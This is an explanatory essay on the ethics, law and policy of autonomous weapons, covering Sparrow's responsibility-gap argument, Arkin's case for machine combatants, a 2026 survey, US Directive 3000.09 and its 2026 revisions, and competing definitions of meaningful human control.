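Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that there is nobody a court should try when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it.

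1. It is wrong to fight a war by means that leave no one who can justly answer for the deaths.
2. Blaming the designers is unfair, because they built the weapon to act on its own.
3. Blaming the commander is unfair, because the commander could not control what the weapon chose to do.
4. Blaming the machine is pointless, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

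Sparrow had in mind robots intelligent enough to have reasons for what they did. The weapons in use now are much simpler. Harpy, for example, attacks radars that match a list, so its makers and users have far less excuse for what it does. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the journal that published Sparrow's, rejects the argument altogether and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

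Designers can sometimes be criminally responsible for what a weapon does. Heller gives the example of a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did, and a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. Critics worry that with so many people involved, each will blame the others. Heller thinks that having many people involved may help a prosecutor, who needs to find only one person who knew about the flaw, and the software's records may show who that was. This does not help when nobody knew about it.

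For commanders, the usual answer to Sparrow is command responsibility, the doctrine that a superior is guilty if they knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The Cove traces the doctrine to Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and finds no settled Australian standard for applying it to targets that an AI system has recommended.

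Command responsibility covers fewer cases here than its name suggests, because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. A weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit one. The commander may be guilty if the soldier who launched the weapon is guilty, but if the soldier made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

Commanders can also be directly guilty if they order an attack knowing that the weapon will almost certainly hit civilians. Under customary law, recklessness is sometimes enough, but the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has attacked the wrong people could hardly claim that they did not expect it to do so again.

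Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what. Armed forces are used to dividing responsibility between those who set the limits and those who act within them. A senior officer could even agree in advance to answer for anything the weapon does. Sparrow's argument, however, is about who deserves the blame, and agreeing to take it does not make the officer deserve it.

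This objection seems weaker when the commander knew the weapon was unpredictable. A commander who releases such a weapon near civilians is gambling with their lives, and it is fair to blame people for a gamble even if they could not foresee its exact outcome.

Few people dispute that a machine cannot be blamed. Heller mentions a small group of legal scholars who think a weapon could act with criminal intent. Even if they are right, punishing a machine would mean little to the victims' families.

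States are responsible as well as individuals. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. A family seeking payment would not have to prove what any programmer knew. The state could still argue that the attack was lawful, and compensation would not establish who was at fault.

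Sparrow's opening premise is that a just war needs someone to answer for its deaths, but existing wars do not meet this standard. Wind can carry bombs aimed at a military base into a nearby town. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank and attacks it has committed no war crime, even if the error was grossly negligent. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons raise a special problem only if they cause more deaths that no one answers for than soldiers do.

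Bo agrees that this gap exists but does not think anyone should accept it as inevitable. She argues that armed forces can use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole system. The intelligence analyst blames the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone can believe they did nothing wrong. AI adds people to the chain, including those who label the training data. It may also lead people to blame the wrong person. As aircraft became more automated, investigators kept holding pilots responsible for flights they controlled less and less. When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system.

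Sparrow's argument therefore does not rule out every autonomous weapon. In most of the cases that worry people, someone was careless, and the law could be changed to hold that person liable. In the rare accident that nobody could have foreseen, autonomous weapons raise the same problem of responsibility as cruise missiles.

### The case for autonomy

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of the view that machines could behave better in war than people. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed, and it does not panic or take revenge.

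1. People in combat are often tired, afraid or vengeful, and this leads them to kill people they should not.
2. Machines have none of these feelings, and in some kinds of fighting they will make fewer wrongful attacks.
3. Armed forces should use whichever means wrongly kills fewer people.
4. So in those kinds of fighting, armed forces should prefer the machine.

Heller goes further and argues that the rule of precautions would oblige a state with a safer machine to use it. Despite his concern about dignity, Heyns acknowledged in a 2013 UN report that such an obligation could exist.

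The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 is among the clearest examples of what Arkin has in mind. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* records that the plane was on a designated commercial airway. The Vincennes fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

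The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane correctly. The plane was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part.

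The error persisted for a while after the battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with what Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had first told the public. Crowe had said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor, but Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475.

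This strongly supports the premise about human weakness, but it does not show that a machine should have made the decision. That depends on the machine's instructions. A rule that took account of the plane's climb might have spared it, but a rule to fire on any unidentified aircraft approaching a ship in battle would have killed the same 290 people sooner. A display that made the climb impossible to miss might also have saved the plane, and would have left the captain in charge. People also fail in the opposite way, by accepting a machine's wrong output without checking it (automation bias).

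The aftermath also casts doubt on the assumption that human control guarantees human accountability. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the investigation faulted the crew and not Aegis. But the documents published with Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) show that the Secretary of Defense approved the findings and directed the withdrawal of an administrative censure. The United States later compensated the victims' families without admitting liability.

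Atrocities can have causes other than fear and anger. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, warns that calm, mechanical violence may lead to more killing. Heyns also thought that decisions over life and death might require compassion. Heller replies that soldiers in combat feel stress and anger far more than pity, and that an army whose soldiers often spared lawful targets could lose a war of self-defence. However, some acts of mercy are lawful and put an army at little disadvantage, and a machine would not perform them unless someone had thought to program them.

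The most disputed premise is that machines will make fewer mistakes. Schwarz and Renic call it "an article of faith". Heller argues that he only needs to compare machines with soldiers. In his view, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would obey the law at least as well as soldiers would. He adds that a machine can train on far more situations than a soldier can, and that no exercise can reproduce a soldier's fear of dying.

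Bo doubts that anyone can make the comparison, because there are few statistics on how often soldiers attack the wrong target. She also points out that most errors will come from people and machines working together. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the first American uses of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Maven advises people and does not attack by itself, so this evidence is more about AI in targeting than about autonomous weapons. It still counts against assuming that the technology will save lives as soon as armed forces adopt it.

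A machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers could still cause more deaths. If it errs half as often but lets a force carry out four times as many attacks, wrongful deaths could double. Heller himself is most persuaded by a related objection, that governments may go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers and expect to kill fewer civilians. He notes that the same is true of most weapons developed in the past century, but that does not make the problem smaller.

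Arkin's conclusion is strongest for fighting at sea and in the air, where there are fewer civilians and sensors work well. Airliners still fly in these areas, and the USS Vincennes shot one down in 1988.

### What the public thinks

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that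 destroys enemy units without human intervention.

People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. Opposition to that system was milder than campaigners might expect, and its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale is 4, though the paper gives it as 3.5. The researchers acknowledge that describing the weapon as defensive may have raised its ratings.

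People's general view of AI predicted their answers best. Each point of belief that AI benefits society went with 0.45 points more support for the six uses combined, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to the combined score, though it lowered support for the fully autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they expected their enemies to have it.

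These answers may matter in politics, and they have some legal standing because Additional Protocol I refers to "the dictates of public conscience", but they cannot settle the moral question. Enthusiasm for AI in general has no bearing on whether a weapon can tell a child at play from a fighter, or whether its victim has been wronged. The survey did not state how often the system would make mistakes, which many respondents would presumably want to know. It also left out Ukraine and Russia, where people are more likely than most to experience the effects of such weapons.

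## "Appropriate levels of human judgment": the United States rule

Directive 3000.09 sets out how the Pentagon must design, test and approve autonomous weapons, but leaves the moral argument about them open. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version in 2012, reviewed the revised version clause by clause in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He notes that the revision kept the wording on human judgment, which has been a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations.

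The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or promise to keep a human in the loop, though people often describe it in these ways.

### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through to use in combat. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off. The people who order or carry out an attack must use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

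The directive creates a procedure through which the Pentagon can approve autonomous weapons, even those that select people as targets. The mistaken belief that it bans such weapons may come from its exemptions for defensive weapons, which cover only those that attack "materiel", the military's word for equipment. A gun that can select people as targets does not qualify, so officials have to review it, but they can still approve it.

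The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and requiring a human in the loop would contradict its definition of an autonomous weapon. Commanders can exercise their judgement before launch. One of the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it does not require anyone to be watching when the weapon attacks.

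### Which weapons need senior approval

Many autonomous weapons have to pass a senior review twice. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must all approve the weapon before formal development. Before it is fielded, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, and so must the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

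Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

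The Phalanx gun, the best-known American autonomous weapon, does not need these signatures when it protects a warship from missiles, because that use fits the second description. Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary procedures for buying arms. Their developers must also record why they think the exemption applies, once before development and again before fielding. Scharre explains that the 2012 version did not require this record, so a weapon could move through the buying process without anyone having to ask whether it needed the review.

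Whether a weapon is exempt depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American military operations, may not use or modify an exempt weapon for a purpose the exemption doesn't cover without first getting approval.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the two senior approvals and the checks attached to them, but the armed services still have separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers review it. The general requirement on human judgement also still applies.

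### A vehicle-hunting munition goes through the review

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that can search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for up to forty minutes and dive on any armoured vehicle of one model. This hypothetical munition would go through the steps set out in the directive.

The Army first has to work out whether the munition needs the senior review. The munition counts as autonomous because its operator would choose only a model of vehicle, and no exemption covers a lethal weapon for attack, so it needs the review. It would still need approval if the Army added a second mode in which the operator picks each vehicle. If the Army is unsure, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and Joint Staff officers. The Army then sends its request to the under secretary for policy.

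For a large programme, formal development begins at a fixed milestone in the buying process. For other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review, when engineers have reduced the main technical risks. Engineers may therefore have built and flown prototypes before the three officials see the request.

The officials must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement as they plan and carry out attacks. For this munition, the commander would presumably need to be able to set the search area, the search time and the type of vehicle, and to learn enough about the area to decide whether to launch.

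The munition must also operate within those limits. If the wind carries it out of its area or the forty minutes run out, it must abort the attack or request instructions from its operator. If enemy jamming has cut the radio link to the operator, it must abort.

The directive requires the Army to account for risks to anything that is not a target, both in the weapon's design and in the plan for using it. The Army must do this in line with the commander's intent, but it does not have to eliminate the risks. The officials would want to know how the software distinguishes an armoured vehicle from a tractor, and what it does when a school bus is parked alongside.

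The Army must show that the design guards against malfunction, tampering and hacking. It also needs plans for realistic tests that include enemy actions such as putting out decoys, and the tests must be more demanding if an unintended attack would have worse consequences. Because the munition uses AI, the Army needs a plan for following the Pentagon's AI principles. It must also have completed a preliminary legal review with the department's general counsel.

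At the second review, before fielding, the Army has to replace most of these plans with results. It must have demonstrated that the controls, training and doctrine allow people to exercise appropriate judgement. It must also have assessed how the munition performs in realistic conditions, and shown through testing that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Army also needs a finished legal review and a way of monitoring changes in the munition's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. The directive counts the operational use of a prototype as fielding, so the Army cannot avoid this review by calling the munition a prototype.

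The approval covers the munition only as the officials reviewed it. A commander might want to use a munition that passed its tests in open desert at the edge of a city, or load a target profile for supply lorries. If the new surroundings or targets differ substantially from those in the original approval, the munition has to go through both reviews again. A major change to its algorithms, or to the countermeasures the Army expects from the enemy, also requires both reviews. A smaller software update needs testing but no new signatures. Somebody has to decide which changes are substantial, and a force at war would have good reason to classify most of them as small.

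This process does not require anyone to look at a vehicle before the munition hits it. The directive also sets no limit on the share of attacks that may hit the wrong object. It requires the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Scharre expects this work to help answer how safe a weapon must be to win approval.

### How flexible "appropriate" is

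In a 2018 working paper for the CCW, the United States called "appropriate" a "flexible term". It said that the right level of judgement could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and circumstances, and even between functions of the same weapon, some of which computers might perform better than people. It emphasised that the machine should help commanders and operators to carry out their intentions.

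This flexibility matters because a uniform rule would handle some cases badly. A rule strict enough for a planned strike on a parked lorry would prevent a ship from defending itself against a missile attack, and one loose enough for the ship would allow too little human judgment over the strike.

But if the right amount of judgement depends on the case, and the Pentagon decides both how much each case requires and whether the weapon meets that requirement, the Pentagon can call almost any amount appropriate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

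The drafters' best reply is that the directive accompanies the phrase with more specific requirements. Scharre reads the 2023 text to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that one aim of the revision was to make sure people inside and outside the Pentagon understood the directive in the same way (*DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, 2023).

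The reply works for the directive as a whole, since a munition that searched until its battery died, with no limit on where the wind carried it, would fail the review. But it is much harder to think of a weapon that would pass all the other tests and fail only because it allowed too little human judgement. The phrase may therefore add less to the review than its prominence in American diplomacy suggests.

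Outsiders also cannot see how strictly officials apply the standard. DefenseScoop (2023), another trade publication, reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the review, so the public cannot tell whether officials have ever rejected one.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart to help officials work out whether a weapon needs review. The table lists the main substantive changes Scharre identifies, with the apparent effect of each in the last column.

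| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does | Looser |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions | Tighter |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No list of changes that require new approval | Two new reviews if the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially | Tighter |
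| Supervised weapons defending a base | People had to be at the same place as the weapon | People can be elsewhere on the network | Looser |
| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles | Senior approval required | Exempt if they target only equipment | Looser |
| AI | No link to the later AI principles | Must follow the principles, and relevant staff must be able to explain and audit the technology | Tighter |

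Commentators at the time emphasised different aspects of the revision. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into the American arsenal. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, found little difference in substance and welcomed the clearer account of which systems need more scrutiny.

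There is some support for both readings. Developers can more easily find out what they have to do, which should speed up approval, but they also have to seek approval again when a weapon changes. The changes on defensive weapons do loosen the rule. Under the old text, someone was close enough to shut down a malfunctioning gun by hand, but that person may now be far away and depend on a network.

Scharre also points out that the exemption for weapons guarding crewed ships and bases is limited to local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but the exemption for those guarding uncrewed vehicles oddly lacks this limit. A supervised gun defending a drone boat could therefore fire at other equipment in a wider range of situations without senior approval.

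### The orders of January and June 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on AI strategy, which Human Rights Watch interprets as having dropped the requirement of human judgement. If it means the rule lapsed, it goes too far. A strategy memo can omit a phrase without repealing the directive that contains it, and the directive was still treated as in force afterwards. In June the president ordered an update to it, and in its summer issue the Arms Control Association described the directive as already requiring appropriate judgement. Human Rights Watch has a stronger case if its point is about priorities, because officers and contractors pay attention to what a defense secretary stresses.

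The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In it, President Trump gave the "Secretary of War", his administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. He also ordered a yearly review of the directive to keep up with what AI systems can do.

The order describes the new version only in general terms. The new version should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it should fit the memorandum's wider policy. Under that policy, agencies should remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", test AI rigorously and ensure that it is controllable, while commanders remain accountable for their obligations. The memorandum does not specify whether the Pentagon should keep the words "appropriate levels of human judgment". Officials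 could cite the passage on barriers to support reducing the senior reviews, or the one on testing to support keeping them.

The 90-day deadline passed by the end of September 2026 at the latest. As of early December, no revised directive could be found in public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a new version without releasing it. The 2023 text remains the latest version outsiders can check.

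### The Senate committee's draft rules

The defence secretary can rewrite the directive, and the deputy secretary can waive parts of it. Congress can make its requirements harder to remove by putting them into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy.

The committee kept the Pentagon's phrase and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had sought a provision to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Most of the wording came from a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority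 accepted it into the draft.

According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that these systems:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include ways to intervene or to end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control;
- give operators adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

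The draft would also write the directive's review process into law. A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reports of near misses would be especially useful because they can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt to them, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

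The list partly addresses the complaint about flexibility. An inspector can check whether a weapon records how it selected a target, but would struggle to determine whether its operator exercised an appropriate level of judgement.

The supervision requirement would be hardest to apply to the vehicle-hunting munition. Under the directive, the munition can search on its own as long as it stops when it reaches its limits. If the Senate's wording means that an operator must be able to step in throughout the flight, the munition could not attack after losing its radio link, and the Army would lose the main military reason for making it autonomous. If the wording means only that the munition must have a supervised mode, little would change. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, which makes the looser reading more likely.

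The draft is stricter on nuclear weapons. It would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, without exceptions. It would still let the military use AI to choose nuclear targets, so a president could make the final decision from a list that software had drawn up. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning that use of AI in a separate bill.

In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) assess the Senate proposals and argue that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians.

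The committee sent its bill to the full Senate on 15 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still used the committee's text to compare the two chambers' bills, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed a version.

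The U.S. House of Representatives' later *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, was a bill awaiting introduction and not yet law. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that the House and Senate have negotiated a compromise. The parts on buying weapons and on research include sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy in uncrewed ships, but no section title in those two parts matches the committee's rules on human judgement. The bill has nine divisions, so the rules could still appear elsewhere in it.

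### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, while the directive was awaiting revision, Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and other autonomous systems. It would be the country's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Hegseth assigned a team called Project Agincourt to set it up. The team is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbows helped to defeat a larger French army, and Hegseth expects cheap drones to defeat expensive weapons in a similar way.

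The project's leaders set the timetable in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to send Trump a choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. It needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if legislation does not come. The Senate committee had proposed a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems in its own draft, so the idea has support in Congress too.

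Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over equipment and personnel that normally belong to the Army, Navy and Air Force. This would fit poorly with the directive, which mostly separates the people who develop weapons from those who use them. The armed services and defence agencies must test autonomous weapons and submit them for review, and combatant commanders must then use them as tested and approved. Special Operations Command already develops and uses weapons, and the directive lists it among the organisations that must submit them for review. The directive predates the Autonomous Warfare Command and does not name it.

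If the new command starts to develop its own weapons, the revised directive will have to make clear that the command must run the same tests and request the same approvals. The project's leaders describe its mission as building drones quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, so its commander will be under pressure to get them into service fast.

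## Meaningful human control

The Pentagon asks whether people can exercise enough judgement over the use of force. Campaigners and many governments call for meaningful human control, which means that people must have real, not just formal, control over each attack. There is no agreed definition, and the main proposals lead to different verdicts on the same weapon.

### Where the phrase came from

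Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in response to a contradiction in British policy. In March 2013 a junior defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note had described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The note called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors, and said this could be "entirely legal".

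A month after the minister spoke, Article 36 (2013), in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, asked what kind of control he was promising. Somebody sets the parameters of a mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, so the group argued that setting parameters could not be enough. It called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

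- Information: the operator and the planners know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the attack, and why anyone or anything has proposed a specific object as a target.
- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The group accepted that one attack could include several objects. But it thought control stopped being meaningful once a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

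Others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, pointed out in *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward* that the shortened phrase could refer to control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. A working off switch might count as control over a weapon even if no one has examined a particular target.

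### Three attempts at a definition

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, proposed a demanding test that required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to suspend the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, replied that commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They argued that if most accepted weapons fail a test, the test cannot show what is new about autonomy.

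They started instead from how armed forces already fight. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide and must rely entirely on sensors and computers, but they consider the pilot to be in control. They contrast the pilot with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without knowing anything about the target. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that meaningful control has three components:

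- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account on the work of philosophers of free will, who ask when a person controls an action well enough to deserve praise or blame for it. They extend the question to actions that people carry out through machines, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

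Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant facts or human reasons change. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if children were present. The system must detect children if they are there, not report them if they are not, and hold fire when it detects them. A record of correct answers does not prove that a system can do this. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well, but it was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon might pass every test in the desert by recognising something that tends to appear near tanks, rather than the tanks themselves.

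Tracing means that responsibility for the outcome leads back to at least one person who understood both what the system could do and their own responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. The paper applies this to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. A pilot who neglects to check the system before take-off, and then cannot override it in an emergency, may be to blame for the crash. If the designers made a proper check impossible, the responsibility leads back to them.

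The ICRC (2021) turned the idea into limits on weapons and their use. Besides its proposed ban on weapons that target people, it wanted to rule out weapons whose effects nobody can adequately understand, predict and explain. It recommended that states regulate all other autonomous weapons through a combination of:

- limits on targets, for example to objects that are military by nature;
- limits on how long, over how large an area and on what scale a force uses the weapon, so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
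- limits on the situation, for example to places without civilians;
- requirements for supervision, so that a person can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

The ICRC based these limits largely on what armed forces already did. Most autonomous weapons operated autonomously only for short periods, and many stayed in one place. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a statement by British campaigners, adds that users must understand the target profile, including which objects might trigger the weapon by mistake.

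### Three cases

The table applies the accounts to a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while the crew watches, a munition that searches a wide area for hours without a radio link, and an analyst who approves targets from a list within seconds. Horowitz and Scharre discuss supervised defensive guns directly. Most of the other verdicts are inferences from an account's wording, and its authors might disagree with them.

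| Case | Article 36 | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Left open; depends on limits on when and where it fires | Passes | Passes if it reliably distinguishes hostile missiles from friendly aircraft | Passes |
| Munition with no link | Fails | Depends on what the commander knows about the area | Depends on how the software reacts to civilians near the target | Fails |
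| Hurried analyst | Fails | Fails, unless other people have checked the targets | Probably fails | Does not apply |

The ship's gun causes the least disagreement. Its crew sets the rules for firing, decides when to switch it on, and can switch it off. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such supervised defences and thought that any workable definition had to allow them. The tracking condition is also a useful check on the software. If a ship's computer treats every Exocet missile as friendly because allies use Exocets, it will fail to protect the crew from an enemy who has bought the same missile.

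The accounts differ most on the munition. The ICRC's limits on time and area, and its requirement for supervision, would rule it out even if it attacked only radars. Horowitz and Scharre do not insist on being able to recall a weapon, so the lack of a communications link does not by itself rule the munition out for them. In their account, the commander must know enough at launch to be sure that any attack during the flight will be lawful. That may be possible over an empty stretch of ocean, but beside a main road the commander's information could be out of date within minutes.

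The Delft philosophers do not treat the distance between the human and the machine as decisive either. A munition that only matches the shape of a vehicle would fail their tracking condition wherever a school bus might stop beside the target. But if its software could recognise the bus and abort as its commander would wish, and someone properly understood the munition and took responsibility for it, it could attack unsupervised and still count as being under meaningful human control, which is an awkward result for campaigners.

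The analyst takes the positive step that Article 36 requires, but lacks the information. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". The few seconds do not by themselves rule out meaningful control, since a fighter pilot may have no longer. It also matters whether other people have examined the target. If software compiled the list and only the analyst looks at it, the analyst is in much the same position as the person watching the light bulb.

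Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, applies tracking and tracing to decision-support systems, citing Lavender and Maven as examples. On his reading, an organisation cannot satisfy the tracing condition just by declaring someone responsible. That person needs suitable training and a real opportunity to act on the responsibility, an opportunity that an analyst with a few seconds per target hardly has.

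Kozlovski also finds a gap in the tracking condition, because the reasons for and against an action do not always favour one option. For example, a commander might weigh the destruction of a headquarters against damage to a power station and find that neither striking nor holding back is clearly better. Somebody still has to choose, but there is no right answer for the software to track, so engineers cannot test whether it does so.

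The ICRC's limits apply only to autonomous weapons, so they do not cover the analyst. Its account is the most concrete of the four, but it sets no limits on a form of targeting that armed forces already use on a large scale.

### Whether the phrase is too vague to enforce

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase could become "an empty platitude". People were still making this complaint eleven years later. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* argues that the phrase has not yet produced a clear and enforceable standard. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the United States criticises the phrase as subjective and ambiguous. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which proposes "meaningful human certification" as an alternative, shows that interpretations can differ widely. Control could mean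 that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or monitors it until impact and can abort the attack.

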